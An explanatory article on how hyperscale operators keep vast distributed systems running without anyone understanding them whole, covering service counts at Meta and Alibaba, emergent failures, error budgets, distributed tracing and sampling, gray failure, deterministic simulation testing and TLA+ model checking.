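# How hyperscale operators run distributed systems no single engineer understands

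## Why no engineer understands the whole system

Hyperscale operators are companies, such as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, that run computing services on hundreds of thousands of machines or more. Their products, such as social networks, search engines and rented virtual servers, are distributed systems, which are sets of programs on many machines that cooperate over a network to provide one service. The largest of these systems consist of thousands of separately written programs that engineers change many times a day, and nobody who works on them can predict in full how the programs will behave together. The companies still keep them running nearly all the time, using working practices that do not require anyone to understand the whole system.

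### One request, end to end

The parts are easiest to understand in the order a request reaches them. *Meta's Hyperscale Infrastructure* (Tang, 2025) describes what happens when someone opens facebook.com. The browser first gets a numeric address from the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. Meta's DNS server returns the address of a small datacentre near the user, one of hundreds around the world. A missing DNS record makes a healthy service unreachable, and a missing record triggered the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025.

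The nearby site stores copies of popular pictures and videos and sends those out directly. A newsfeed differs from user to user, so the site forwards requests for it over Meta's private network to one of the company's tens of regions. A region is a group of datacentres within a few miles of each other that can hold up to a million servers. Public clouds divide each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more datacentres with separate power and networking, so that a power cut in one zone leaves the others running. The nearest equivalent at Meta is the main switchboard, a power unit whose failure can shut down 10,000 to 20,000 servers. Meta's software spreads the copies of each program across several switchboards.

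Inside the region, a load balancer, a program that distributes requests across many identical servers, passes the request to one of tens of thousands of frontend machines. The code there assembles the page by calling services. A service is a program with a defined interface that does one job for other programs, such as caching photos or counting requests. It usually runs as many identical copies, called instances. Some services are databases, which split their data into shards and keep several replicas of each shard on different machines. Services also call other services. *Meta's Hyperscale Infrastructure* reports on the order of 10,000 backend services.

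At this size some machine is always failing, and a few simple mechanisms hide most of the failures from users. A load balancer sends each instance a small test request, called a health check, every few seconds and stops routing traffic to instances that do not answer. A timeout is the longest a caller waits for a reply, and a retry is a second attempt after the first fails or times out. A lease is a right that expires unless it is renewed. For example, one database replica might hold a ten-second lease to accept writes, and if its machine dies, the lease lapses and another replica takes over. These mechanisms cannot reliably distinguish a dead machine from a slow one, and a retry sent to a slow service adds to its load, which can cause more timeouts and retries. In a metastable failure, this loop keeps the system overloaded after the original fault is gone.

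Engineers separate the data plane, which handles users' requests, from the control plane, which configures and manages the resources the data plane uses. Meta's ServiceRouter, which directs billions of calls between services every second, has this structure. Its controllers work out which service instances exist and how long it takes to reach them, and write the result to a central database. Millions of routers, many of them library code inside the services themselves, read copies of that database and direct the calls. The controllers can therefore stop for a while without stopping traffic, but a wrong entry in the database can reach every router that reads it.

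### Size and rate of change

The best public count of such a system is in *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023), which found 18,500 active services and over 12 million instances at Meta on 21 December 2022. In a microservice architecture, a product is made up of many small services. The paper gives the number of connections between services as 393,622 in its analysis and as over 180,000 in its summary of findings, and does not explain the difference. Even the smaller number is more connections than anyone could hold in mind.

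Meta's system also changes constantly. Over the 22 months of records, the number of instances almost doubled. This growth came mostly from new functions and much less from extra copies of old ones. In the same period, 180,000 new service names appeared, 89.7% of which Meta later retired. That percentage overstates how much the system changed, because an internal platform for machine-learning models gives every model its own service name, and these names made up 60% of the services on an average day. Excluding that platform and a scheduler for training jobs, Meta had 7,400 services at the end of the period. Of all such regular services in the records, 40% existed throughout and 7.7% lasted less than a week.

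Individual requests vary as much as the map does. Huye and colleagues collected 87,000 traces in a day of the background work triggered by opening the notifications tab in one of Meta's apps. A trace records one request's path through every service that handled it. The median trace contained 498 calls to 13 services, and the largest 1% contained at least 8,911 calls. The researchers could tell little about the size or shape of a trace from where the request entered the system.

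Tang reports more than 100,000 live configuration changes a day at Meta, each of which can reach millions of running programs within seconds. More than 10,000 product developers work on the frontend code, and a new version goes out to over half a million servers every three hours. At Alibaba, *Complexity at Scale* (2025) found tens of thousands of microservices and daily churn similar in scale to Meta's. A few services carried most of the load there, but the busiest services, the most connected ones and the ones with the most instances were often different, so an engineer cannot just learn the important ones. The connections between services at run time also differed from those on the static map. Earlier studies of Alibaba had mostly used a 12-hour sample, which, according to *Complexity at Scale*, was too short to give much confidence that they were complete. Companies cannot yet be compared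 exactly because, according to Huye and colleagues, each study defines "service" in its own way or leaves it undefined.

### How working parts add up to a failure

The behaviour of a large system often does not follow from the behaviour of its parts. If it did, size alone would be manageable. Emergent behaviour appears in the whole system but in none of its parts alone. In computing, it is a problem when it causes an outage even though the parts are following their specifications.

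*Winter storm STELLA*, a 2017 SNAFUcatchers report by the Ohio State University researcher David Woods, describes a failure in which one program malfunctioned and the other components involved worked as designed. Engineers at one company found that a normally reliable server had become so slow that listing the files in a directory took minutes, though the server itself looked healthy. Downstream, a log-processing program called Logstash was accepting messages only intermittently, so unsent messages filled the server's network buffer and the server's own logging began to stall. An audit tool on the server wrote every command an operator typed to that same log, so each command hung until the attempt to write it timed out, including the commands the engineers were using to find the fault. They considered a downstream cause only late in the response, and killing Logstash fixed the problem.

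The same pattern can occur worldwide. In June 2025 someone inserted a policy record with blank fields into a Google Cloud database. According to Google's incident report, which Willison (2025) quotes, the database copied the record to every region within seconds because quota management is global, and the program that read it crashed in each region. The bug was a missing check for blank fields, but it became a worldwide outage because of the copying, which was working properly.

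Woods's report generalizes from cases like the Logstash one to what it calls Woods' Theorem, which holds that as a system grows more complex, "the accuracy of any single agent's own model of that system decreases rapidly". The reasoning is that nobody sees running software directly. Engineers look at screens, type commands and infer what must be happening underneath, so each engineer's mental model is partial to begin with, and it goes stale as colleagues change the system. In all three of the report's incidents, experts were surprised to discover dependencies in systems they ran every day. Woods and his colleagues call such hidden weaknesses "dark debt", a participant's term. Unlike ordinary technical debt, which is a shortcut in the code that engineers know about and can clean up later, dark debt lies in the interactions between distant parts. Reading any one part will not reveal it, and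 it stays invisible until something fails.

"Theorem" is too strong a word, since the report offers no proof and its evidence is three incidents that companies chose to present to about 20 people at a workshop. None of the three companies described a system on the scale of Meta's. The more modest claim that no individual's model of a large and changing system is complete seems safe, and the Meta figures make it hard to doubt. How fast accuracy falls is unknown. The report also addresses the objection that better design, code review and testing would prevent dark debt, pointing out that the companies had already used these methods on the systems that failed. This doesn't show how many other failures the methods had prevented.

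Richard Cook, a physician, had reached similar conclusions about hospitals two decades earlier in a short essay on patient safety, *How Complex Systems Fail*. Engineers adopted it, and a Kitchen Soap blog post on web operations with the same title calls it required reading for the industry. Cook argues that important systems have many layers of defence, so a catastrophe needs several small faults to coincide. Such faults are always present, because removing them all would cost too much and it is difficult to see beforehand which will matter. A complex system therefore always runs partly broken, and the people who work on it keep it going by constantly making small adjustments. Cook concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, not of any component, and that naming one "root cause" after an accident is a mistake.

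In another STELLA incident, a site stayed up because some of its machines were already partly broken. An engineer changed an installation script to build a single test server, and the script began upgrading the web server software on several hundred machines. The new version would not start. The site survived on a handful of machines whose automatic updater had broken some time before, so they were still running the old version.

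Cook also warns that change creates new forms of failure. A technology that removes frequent small faults may make rare large ones possible, and several more changes may follow before anyone finds out. This is a serious risk at 100,000 configuration changes a day. However, the essay offers little data, and its argument against root causes is hard to refute because a determined investigator can always find one more contributing factor. Incident reports do tend to fit the argument. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on GitHub Actions Aug 26 incident* lists seven contributors from GitHub's own account, including growing daily load, a problem in another GitHub system that added to it, and protective limits set about 10% too high.

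### Local understanding and ownership

Operators rely on a division of labour instead of full understanding. Every part of the system has a team that owns it and has a working knowledge of it, but not of the whole. Huye and colleagues write that teams at Meta have complete control over how they build and maintain their services, and that the overall structure grows without central coordination.

Their measurements help explain why this can work. Most services are small, and half expose a single endpoint, an operation that other programs can call. The calls a service makes directly are also much more regular than the paths requests take through the whole system. Where a request entered the system did not predict its path, but a given operation in a given service tended to call the same set of others. Depending on the type of request, between 72% and 82% of the operations that called others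 had one set that they called more than half the time. A team can thus learn what its own service normally does and which services it communicates with, even though no one can understand the whole system.

Meta's file system for videos and photos keeps its index in a separate database. That database uses a third system to divide up its data, and the third system relies on ServiceRouter to find machines. ServiceRouter stores its own records in a data store that depends on nothing else. Because of this layering, an engineer on the file system can work for a long time without studying that data store.

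Ownership here means responsibility for how a part runs, not necessarily an exclusive right to edit its code. Tang says the vast majority of Meta's projects do not enforce strict ownership rules on code changes, so that engineers from other teams can contribute. Many product developers write only small functions and leave deployment and scaling to a shared platform, whose engineers are responsible for that work. It is most important that every running part has people who know how it should behave, find out when it doesn't, and can repair it.

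Everything else hyperscale operators do to stay in control depends on this ownership. Teams use shared practices (traces, simulation tests, staged releases, fault experiments, drills and incident reviews) to deal with the interactions between parts, which no team owns. Each practice produces findings, which are useful only if they reach someone who understands the part concerned. In the STELLA incidents, responders began with partial mental models of the system, then tested guesses against it and revised their models as they went. They also relied on knowing which colleague was expert in what.

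### Reliability targets and error budgets

Teams that do not know each other's systems still need to agree on how well those systems must work. Site reliability engineering, a discipline that Google developed and described in a widely read book, gives them a way to do so. Site reliability engineers keep production systems working, often by writing software. Their basic tool is the service-level objective, which Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines as a target value, or range of values, for some measured quality of a service. The measurement is called the service-level indicator, for example the share of valid requests that succeed or the time a reply takes. Engineers describe availability in "nines", so 99% is two nines and 99.999% is five.

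No target is 100%, and the gap is the error budget, the amount of failure that the target allows in a period. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so a 99.95% target over that period allows 21.6 minutes of failure. If a bad release takes the service down completely for 15 minutes on the third day, the team has used 69% of its budget and has 6.6 minutes left for the rest of the period. A 99.9% target would allow 43.2 minutes, and a 99.99% target only 4.32.

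According to Datadog's Google talk *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, product managers and reliability engineers have to agree on the reliability target before they can use the error budget. Many teams also agree in advance on what to do when the budget runs out, which is typically to halt new features until reliability recovers. The budget settles a long-standing dispute between people who want to release faster and people who want fewer outages, since both can refer to the same number.

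Measuring availability in minutes suits a service that is either up or down. Google's *Embracing Risk* says that a time-based measure is usually not meaningful for its global services, because the company is nearly always serving at least some traffic somewhere. Counting requests avoids this problem. A service that receives 100 million requests a day and aims for 99.95% availability can fail 1.5 million of them in 30 days, whether in one short outage or in scattered errors all month. The length of the period also matters. Surfing Complexity's *Life comes at you fast* notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had one nine of availability over the preceding 60 days and two nines over the preceding 90.

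A published objective lets one team depend on another's service without studying its internals, but the services' objectives together do not guarantee how the whole system will perform. Suppose a request needs 13 services, the median in Meta's notification traces, and each works 99.95% of the time and fails independently. All 13 then work about 99.35% of the time (0.9995¹³), which means some 280 minutes of failure over 30 days, although each team's objective allows only 21.6. Caches and retries reduce the actual failure time, but shared dependencies break the assumption of independence, and the calculation no longer applies. Operators therefore also set objectives at the point where the user's request arrives. These count every failed request whatever its cause, including interactions nobody foresaw, but the engineers on duty must then work out which of the services behind it was responsible.

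## Seeing what a running system does through metrics, logs and traces

To find the service responsible for a failure, engineers use telemetry, the data that running programs emit about their work. The main kinds are metrics, logs and traces.

A metric is a number that a program reports at regular intervals, such as how many requests failed in the last ten seconds. Metrics produce little data because the program adds up thousands of requests before it reports anything, and the amount stays the same when traffic doubles. But the totals leave out the details of individual requests. A graph may show that failures rose from 0.1% to 0.4% at 14:05, but nobody can tell from it which requests failed.

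A log is a series of timestamped records, usually one for each event, such as a failed attempt to reach a database. Logs keep the detail that metrics discard, but they grow with traffic, and each program records only its own events. A busy service handles many requests at once and mixes their entries together, so an engineer with the logs of 13 services cannot easily tell which lines belong to the same request. A trace links the work each service did for one request and shows how long each service took. Traces produce a lot of data, so operators keep only a small share of them.

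Telemetry systems can also cause failures. The Logstash failure described in the STELLA report began in a program that processed logs, and a new telemetry service caused OpenAI's December 2024 outage.

### How a trace comes together

Most tracing systems today follow the design of Google's Dapper. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) described the system after more than two years of use. Research prototypes came earlier, but the Dapper team believed theirs was the first published account of a large tracing system in production. A single Google search could involve thousands of machines, and an engineer who saw that searches were slow might not know which services were in use that week.

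The unit of a trace is the span, a record of one piece of work with its start and end times. Usually a span covers one call from a service to another. In the Dapper paper's example, a request reaches a front-end server A, which calls B and C, and C has to call D and E before it can answer. The tracing library gives the whole request a random trace identifier. It also gives each span its own identifier and notes the identifier of the span that caused it, called the parent. With small numbers in place of the real 64-bit ones, the records look like this:

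| Work | Trace | Span | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A handles the request | 900 | 1 | none |
| A calls B | 900 | 2 | 1 |
| A calls C | 900 | 3 | 1 |
| C calls D | 900 | 4 | 3 |
| C calls E | 900 | 5 | 3 |

The identifiers have to travel with the request, which engineers call passing the context. Inside a program, Dapper attaches them to the thread handling the request and copies them to any work the thread defers. Between programs, the library that makes remote calls sends them along with the call. Nearly all Google programs used the same few libraries, so the Dapper team could add the tracing code there instead of asking application developers to add it. Only 40 C++ programs and 33 Java programs, out of thousands, needed manual work.

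In Dapper, each machine writes its spans to a local file, and a background program sends them to a central database, where each trace has one row, with a column for each span. Dapper keeps this data out of the replies that services send each other, because a trace can contain thousands of spans while a reply is often smaller than ten kilobytes. Half the data arrived in the database within 15 seconds. About three-quarters of the time, 98% of it arrived within two minutes, but at other times that could take many hours.

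Analysis software rebuilds the call tree by gathering all spans with the same trace identifier and placing each one under its parent. Clocks on different machines disagree, so the raw times can show a server receiving a call before the caller sent it. The software therefore uses the times when the caller sent the call and received the reply as limits on when the server could have done its work.

### Canopy and OpenTelemetry

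A tree of calls describes services that send a request and wait for the response. It fits badly when programs communicate through queues or when one piece of work has several causes. *Canopy* (Kaldor, Mace and colleagues, 2017) describes how Facebook, now Meta, handled these cases. In Canopy, programs emit small events marked with the trace identifier, and separate software later assembles these into a model of the request. Engineers could therefore change the model without changing the tracing code in every service. The assembling software also has to cope with gaps, since phones lose their connections and some services lack tracing code. It waits for a set time, for example ten minutes after the first event, then closes spans that have no recorded end and corrects for differences between clocks. At the time of the paper, Canopy handled 1.3 billion traces a day.

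In March 2017, engineers used it to find out why the average time to display the first part of a Facebook page had risen by 300 milliseconds, or about 13%. They split that time by component and found that the servers and the network had barely changed, but the browser was spending longer on its own work and on fetching files. Facebook's servers predict which files a page will need and send them early, and the share of style files they predicted correctly had dropped by 5%. The engineers then grouped the data by the pieces of the page, each of which belongs to a product team, and found that one piece, which handled user input, had added 10 kilobytes of style files. Its team had launched a feature that needed different files, and the prediction software had no record of the change. Each part was working properly, and the engineers fixed the problem by reconfiguring the prediction software.

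Google and Facebook could build tracing into libraries they controlled, but most companies run software from many suppliers and need a common way to pass the context between programs. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project formed in 2019 from two earlier ones, supplies common libraries and data formats for metrics, logs and traces, so a company can instrument its programs once and send the data to the analysis tool of its choice. According to The Main Thread, a software newsletter, OpenTelemetry by default passes the context in a web header called traceparent, which became a recommendation of the web standards body W3C in 2020. The header holds a trace identifier, which stays the same throughout the request, and a parent identifier, which each service replaces with its own span's identifier before calling the next. If one service fails to pass the header on, later spans are recorded in a new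 trace with no link to the original request.

### Which traces to keep

Keeping every trace would take a lot of storage. A Dapper span averaged 426 bytes, and the median trace in Meta's notification data had 498 calls, so a trace of that size would need about 212 kilobytes. At 10,000 requests a second, that comes to roughly 183 terabytes a day for one product. Recording traces also takes time. When Sigelman and colleagues traced every request in a web search cluster, average latency rose by 16.3%, but tracing 1 in 1,024 caused no measurable slowdown.

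Operators therefore trace only a sample of requests. The method with the least overhead, head sampling, decides at random when a request arrives. That decision is passed along with the trace context, so either every service records the request or none does. Sigelman and colleagues argued that this is enough for busy services, because a pattern worth noticing will turn up thousands of times. It works less well for rare faults. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests a second, a fault hits 1 request in 100,000, and the operator keeps 1 trace in 1,000. The fault then occurs every 10 seconds on average, but the operator captures a trace of it only about every 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours. Some 1,000 requests fail in that time. The wait for the first trace has a roughly 5% chance of exceeding eight hours, and an engineer who wants ten examples to compare should expect to wait more than a day.

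Tail sampling waits until a request has finished before deciding whether to keep its trace. A central collector assembles each trace, keeps those with errors or long delays, and discards the rest. This can catch nearly every rare fault, but the services must first record and send data for every request.

*The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) proposed a third method, retroactive sampling. Every machine records every request, but only in its own memory, where new data eventually overwrites old. When a program detects a symptom, such as an error code or an unusually long wait, it fires a trigger that names the trace. Each machine the request visited already holds the addresses of its neighbours on the route. A coordinator follows these addresses and collects each machine's part of the trace before it is overwritten. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the default of one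 gigabyte of memory per machine leaves about a minute to do this. In their tests, following the addresses took less than a tenth of a second.

They compared the methods on a benchmark of 93 services, modelled on Alibaba's traces, in which 1% of requests counted as faulty:

| Method | Faulty requests with a complete trace | Most traffic sent to the collector | Peak throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 1% | about 1% | 1.4 MB/s | about the same as without tracing |
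| Tail sampling | about 100% at 1,000 requests a second, 28% at 3,000 | 78 MB/s | 14% lower |
| Retroactive sampling | 99–100% at every load | 2.6 MB/s | less than 3.5% lower |

Tail sampling did badly under load because the services produced spans faster than the network and the collector could take them and began to drop some, leaving incomplete traces that were of little use. The comparison somewhat favours retroactive sampling, since the benchmark itself labelled the faulty requests and fired the triggers, so no symptom was missed. In production, the method works only for faults that a program can recognise within about a minute, which excludes replies that are wrong but quick and well formed. Retroactive sampling has started to reach ordinary tools. VictoriaMetrics (2026), which sells monitoring software, presented a version for OpenTelemetry at the KubeCon Europe conference and reported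 that, in its own benchmark, it used far less traffic, processing and memory than tail sampling.

### Monitoring, observability and cardinality

Engineers disagree about whether these practices need the new name "observability". Monitoring usually means watching measurements chosen in advance and raising an alarm when one crosses a limit. Observability comes from control theory, where a system is observable if an outsider can work out its internal state from its outputs. The blog post *Paper Review* (gpatney, 2025) gives the common software definition, which is how well someone can do this from logs, metrics and traces. Some engineers want a stricter definition, under which a system is observable when people can answer questions nobody had thought of without first adding new code. By that definition, a system with all three kinds of data may be well monitored but not observable. Sceptics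 reply that good operations teams have always worked this way and that the new word mainly helps vendors sell tools.

Some tools fit both sides of this distinction. Sigelman and colleagues called Dapper a "monitoring platform", but they were especially pleased by uses they had not planned. Engineers used Canopy in both ways too. Over six months, its most popular measurement, page load time, appeared in 23,224 queries, while the median measurement appeared in only 70. Kaldor and colleagues say it is hard to predict what information an investigation will need, and engineers solve most problems by combining a few common measurements with less common ones. The stricter definition is still more useful for hyperscale systems, because their worst failures come from interactions that nobody foresaw.

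Engineers care about cardinality, the number of different values a field can take, because a typical metrics database stores a separate series of numbers for every combination of labels. A request counter labelled with 30 regions, 200 operations and 10 result codes needs up to 60,000 series. Adding a label for each of a million users raises the maximum to 60 billion, so teams leave such labels out. But engineers may need one of those missing labels to isolate a fault that affects only one customer, or only one version of a phone app on one network.

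Operators usually solve this by storing one row per request, with a column for each property, and calculating totals only when somebody runs a query. Canopy builds such tables from its traces. Rows, like traces, grow with traffic, so operators sample them too, which may leave no rows for a rare combination of properties. Canopy lets teams write their own sampling rules, such as collecting extra traces for one operation or one datacentre, which helps a team that already suspects where the trouble is.

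### Gray failure

All of these methods depend on some program detecting that something is wrong. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) examines incidents at Azure, Microsoft's cloud, in which the programs responsible for detecting problems missed them. It defines gray failure as a state in which a system passes its own health checks but at least one application using it detects a problem. A complete crash is easier to handle because both the application and the system's checks detect it, and automatic recovery begins.

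In one kind of incident, a faulty driver cut a customer's virtual server off from the network. Azure's management software kept receiving the server's regular "alive" messages, because these went through a program on the same physical machine rather than the broken connection, so it did nothing until the customer complained. In another, a storage server was almost full, but a bug hid this from the software that decides where to put data. That software kept sending data to the server until the server crashed, and did the same after each restart. Eventually a failure detector took the server out of service, which left less room on the others, and they began to fail in the same way.

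Spare equipment can make gray failure worse. The network routes traffic around a switch that fails completely, but keeps sending traffic through one that silently drops a few packets. If a request fans out to m servers through a network with n core switches, the chance that it crosses a particular switch is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m. For 16 switches and 100 servers, that is 99.8%, so one bad switch delays almost every such request. Adding switches also makes it more likely that one of them is bad.

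Gray failure also makes it harder for a team to understand its own part of the system. When a storage or network fault stopped a virtual server from reaching its disk, the server crashed, and automatic checks might attribute the crash to the team that ran the servers. Huang and colleagues report that teams blamed each other because none had clear evidence.

They recommend checking several signs of health instead of a single "alive" message, and sending test traffic that resembles what customers do. They also combine reports from many machines, and by matching disk failures to a map of the network they traced many incidents to overloaded storage or to switches that had restarted unexpectedly. They do not expect to close the gap completely, because a cloud provider cannot follow how every customer uses it and too much test traffic can make a struggling system worse. They base their claim that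 gray failure lies behind most cloud incidents on their own experience at Azure and do not publish a count. Li and Huang (2024) made a similar claim with further Azure cases in the conference talk *Gray Failure*.

### What traces leave out

The evidence that tracing speeds up diagnosis is mostly testimony. Sigelman and colleagues report that even Google's most experienced engineers regularly guessed wrong about why a search was slow, and that traces often settled the question. A team in Google's advertising business estimated that Dapper had helped it cut latency about a hundredfold. Some 200 engineers used Dapper's interface on a typical weekday. These reports suggest that people found it valuable, but the Dapper team did not time diagnoses with and without traces, and teams that credited tracing may also have been improving speed in other ways. Sigelman and colleagues also report that Dapper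 had generally been more useful for performance problems than for finding faults, and that its bulk analysis was too slow for emergencies involving shared storage.

Traces also cover only what the instrumented code records. The operating system, a program that uses an unusual communication library, and a supplier's service that ignores the trace header all appear as gaps or unexplained time. An engineer, or a language-model agent reading the same telemetry, sees a slow span but no reason for it. Sometimes the reason is in another request. The Dapper paper gives the example of a request that is slow only because others were ahead of it in a queue. When a program handles several requests as one batch, Dapper may attribute all the work to one of them.

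Retroactive sampling helps diagnose queueing delays, because a trigger can also collect traces of the requests that came just before. Zhang and colleagues sent a burst of ten expensive requests to a file system. The trigger fired on a cheap request that had been stuck behind the first of them, and the ten traces it collected included the one for the request that caused the delay. But someone had to guess beforehand that the queue was worth watching.

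Even a complete trace records only what happened, and engineers usually want to know what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose A calls B and C at the same time, and B takes 80 milliseconds while C takes 100. Making C instant would save only 20 milliseconds, even though C is the slower call, because A would still have to wait for B. Engineers can work that out by hand, but it is much harder to tell whether an outage would have happened without the release that went out ten minutes earlier, or whether a shorter timeout would have prevented it. To find out, they would have to run the same events again with one thing changed, and a production system never repeats itself exactly.

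## Testing systems in simulation and proving designs correct

Engineers can repeat events exactly by running a system in a simulator that controls everything that varies between runs, such as the clock, the network, the disks and the order in which programs run. Some companies test their databases this way before release. Others check the design itself, using software that works through every state the design allows. Both methods mainly target concurrency faults, which appear only when events on different threads or machines happen in an unlucky order.

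### Why ordinary tests miss concurrency faults

An ordinary test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the result with the right answer, so it covers only the order of events that occurred in that run. Hillel Wayne, writing for Antithesis (2026), a company that sells simulation testing, gives an example. Two threads, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side, share a counter that starts at zero. Each thread checks whether the counter is zero and, if so, adds one. The counter should end at one, but if both threads check before either adds, it ends at two.

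If the check and the addition count as one step each, the two threads' four steps can happen in six orders, four of which give the wrong answer. Yet Wayne ran the program 100,000 times without a failure. In another six million runs it failed eight times, or about once in 750,000. Failures are probably this rare because one thread has nearly always finished before the other starts. At that rate, a test of 100,000 runs would miss the fault about seven times out of eight, but a service that executed the same code 10,000 times a second would hit it roughly every 75 seconds.

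The number of possible orders rises steeply with more machines and more steps. In *Project C2*, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) announcement, Brooker (2026) says a single round of Paxos among three machines has over 90,000. Paxos is a protocol that lets several machines agree on a value even if some of them fail. One way to reach a number that large is to count the possible orders of message deliveries. A machine asks all three, including itself, to prepare, and each replies with a promise. Once two promises have arrived, it asks all three to accept a value, and each replies again. That makes 12 deliveries, six in each phase.

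Each phase has three requests and three replies, and each reply must follow its request, so the six deliveries can happen in 6!/2³ = 90 orders. The second phase can start before the first has finished. In 18 of the 90 first-phase orders, two deliveries are still outstanding when the second phase starts, and they can fall among its six deliveries in 28 ways. In the other 72 orders, one is outstanding and can fall in 7 ways. The total is 90 × (18 × 28 + 72 × 7) = 90,720. This count assumes that no message gets lost, and Brooker notes that lost packets, retries and duplicates make the number grow exponentially. If three machines each take ten independent steps, those steps can happen in about 5.6 trillion orders.

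Large operators process so many events that they encounter rare orderings anyway. According to Brooker, one-in-a-million errors happened a few times a second at AWS in 2015 and now happen thousands of times a second. He reports that subtle bugs cluster in the code that handles errors and failures, which runs less often than the rest. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) cites a 2014 study by Yuan and colleagues in which incorrect handling of non-fatal errors caused 92% of catastrophic failures in the distributed systems examined. A useful test therefore has to produce both unusual event orderings and faults.

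### Deterministic simulation testing

Deterministic simulation testing runs the real code of a whole distributed system inside one program, with simulated machines around it. The program takes a seed, a number that starts its random generator, and the seed fixes everything that follows. In outline:

```
simulate(seed):
    rng   = random generator started from seed
    clock = 0
    start the real code on several simulated machines
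    queue = first client requests and timers

    while clock < time limit:
        if rng says so:
            add a fault to queue      # crash, network split, disk error
        event = earliest event in queue (rng breaks ties)
        clock = event.time            # jump ahead, no waiting
        run the real code on event until it has to wait
        for each message, disk write or timer it started:
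            rng picks the delay, or drops the message
            add the result to queue
        if any invariant is false:
            print seed and stop
```

The simulator's loop runs on one thread, so events happen one at a time in an order that the loop alone sets. The code under test runs unchanged, except that its calls to the network, the disk and the clock go to the simulator. Because the clock is simulated, it can jump ahead 30 seconds without waiting if nothing is due in that time. An invariant is a statement that must always be true, for example that no two replicas ever hold different data for the same committed write.

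Suppose replica A holds a ten-second lease to accept writes. It confirms that the lease is valid and starts writing to its disk. The simulator's random number generator draws a 12-second delay for that write. The lease expires, replica B takes over and commits a different write in the same position, and then A's write completes. This violates the invariant, and the simulator prints the random seed. On real machines, engineers might wait months for a delay in that place. With the seed, they can replay the failure as often as they like, adding log lines as they go.

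Replaying a run from its seed works only if nothing random gets in from outside the simulation. If the code reads the real clock or starts a second thread, the same seed can produce a different run. A code change can also alter how many random numbers a run uses, and after that the old seed leads to different events. A clean rerun after a fix is therefore weak evidence that the fix worked, so engineers also need to run many new seeds.

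*FoundationDB* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known system built this way, a database that Apple and Snowflake use in production. Its developers wrote the simulator before the database. They ran one single-threaded process per processor core and wrote the code in Flow, their own extension of C++, which let the simulator control every wait.

The simulator breaks machines, racks and whole datacentres, and corrupts disk writes that had not finished when a machine restarted. The database code also has many points where the simulator can make it behave in an unusual but permitted way, such as returning an error from an operation that usually succeeds. The simulator randomly chooses the cluster size, settings, workload and faults for each run. The engineers tune the fault rate because a cluster that fails constantly reaches only a few states. They can also mark a condition in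 the code, such as a full buffer, and count how many runs reached it. If too few did, they add faults or workloads that make it more likely.

FoundationDB's engineers detect errors by running workloads whose correct result is easy to check. *Simulation and Testing* describes one that arranges data in a ring and runs transactions that change the links while keeping the ring whole. If two transactions interfere, the ring can break. Other tests do enough damage to stop the database, then repair the simulated hardware and check that the database recovers. The engineers competed informally to design the fault that exposed the most bugs. The winner was "swizzle-clogging", which blocks the network connections of a random group of machines one by one and then unblocks them in a random order.

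The FoundationDB team runs tens of thousands of simulations a night and estimates that it has done the equivalent of about a trillion processor-hours of simulation. The estimate gives extra credit for simulating faults more severe than those in real life, so it does not measure the computing time actually used. Even if 30,000 random runs all pass in one night, the team can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 10,000 such runs would fail.

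Zhou and colleagues report that CloudKit, an Apple service, ran FoundationDB for more than 500,000 disk-years without any data corruption. An engineer quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024) recalls that the team reached roughly zero bugs and could then develop much faster. Both accounts come from people who built the system, and there is no version of FoundationDB developed without a simulator to compare it with. But the team trusted its simulator enough to upgrade clusters by restarting every process at once, whereas most operators replace machines gradually so that they can reverse the upgrade.

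TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026) describes a database for financial applications whose replicas must match byte for byte. Its simulator checks the internal state of each replica, which permits stricter invariants than a test that only sends requests and reads replies. Such a test would pass if two of three replicas answered every request while the third was stuck. One of the stricter invariants is that a replica that restarts with an undamaged log should not normally need help from the others, because if all of them crashed together and each waited for help, the cluster would never come back. Another is that if each replica has lost six of nine blocks of data but every block survives on at least one replica, the replicas must recover all nine.

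Antithesis sells simulation testing for software that was not designed for it. It runs the customer's programs in a deterministic hypervisor, software that runs virtual machines in a way that makes every run repeatable. Will Wilson, who co-wrote the FoundationDB paper, heads the company. In April, Antithesis released tools that let AI coding agents, language models that write and run code over many steps, use the simulator without human help (Antithesis, 2026). The company had already raised $105 million in a round led by one of its customers, the trading firm Jane Street. *Verifying that AI-developed software actually works*, Antithesis' advertisement for a product demonstration, credits the service with finding more than 75 severe bugs at MongoDB that all other testing had missed. That is marketing, but Jane Street's decision to invest is some evidence that the product is useful.

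Simulation is also common inside AWS, according to Brooker and Desai. Developers there use it to replay orders of events that caused past bugs, to try random orders or, if a test is small enough, to try every possible order. Brooker and Desai add that many experienced engineers who join the company have never come across the technique.

### Checking a design with TLA+

A simulator runs real code but only samples the possible orders of events, while a model checker covers every order in a much smaller formal description of the design. Engineers at Amazon write many of these descriptions in TLA+, a language that Leslie Lamport, the inventor of Paxos, based on set theory and logic. A description lists the system's variables, their starting values and the steps that can change them, including crashes and lost messages. It also states the properties that must hold.

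The checker, TLC, begins with the starting state and takes every possible step from there. It records each new state, checks the invariants and continues until it finds no new states or an invariant fails. If an invariant fails, it prints the steps that led to the failure. Described this way, Wayne's two-thread program has only ten states, and the one in which the counter reads two is four steps from the start. TLC therefore immediately found the fault that had not appeared in 100,000 runs. Wayne's first description, however, treated the check and the addition as a single step, so neither thread could interrupt the other between them. That version has four states, all correct, and TLC reported no problem.

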